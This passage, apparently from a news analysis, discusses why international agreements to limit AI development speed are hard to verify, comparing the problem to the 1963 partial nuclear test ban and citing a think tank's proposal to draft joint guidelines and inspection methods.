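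None of these results limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel shows each side some of the other's accidents, but not whether the other is holding back, which would be much harder to check. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect from a distance. A data centre training the next AI model likewise looks much the same from outside as one answering ordinary questions.

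Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but each country would have to accept inspectors whom the other trusts. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. That work can begin before either government accepts a limit. It also gives each a modest way to test the other's good faith, since a government that won't discuss inspection is unlikely to accept a speed limit later.
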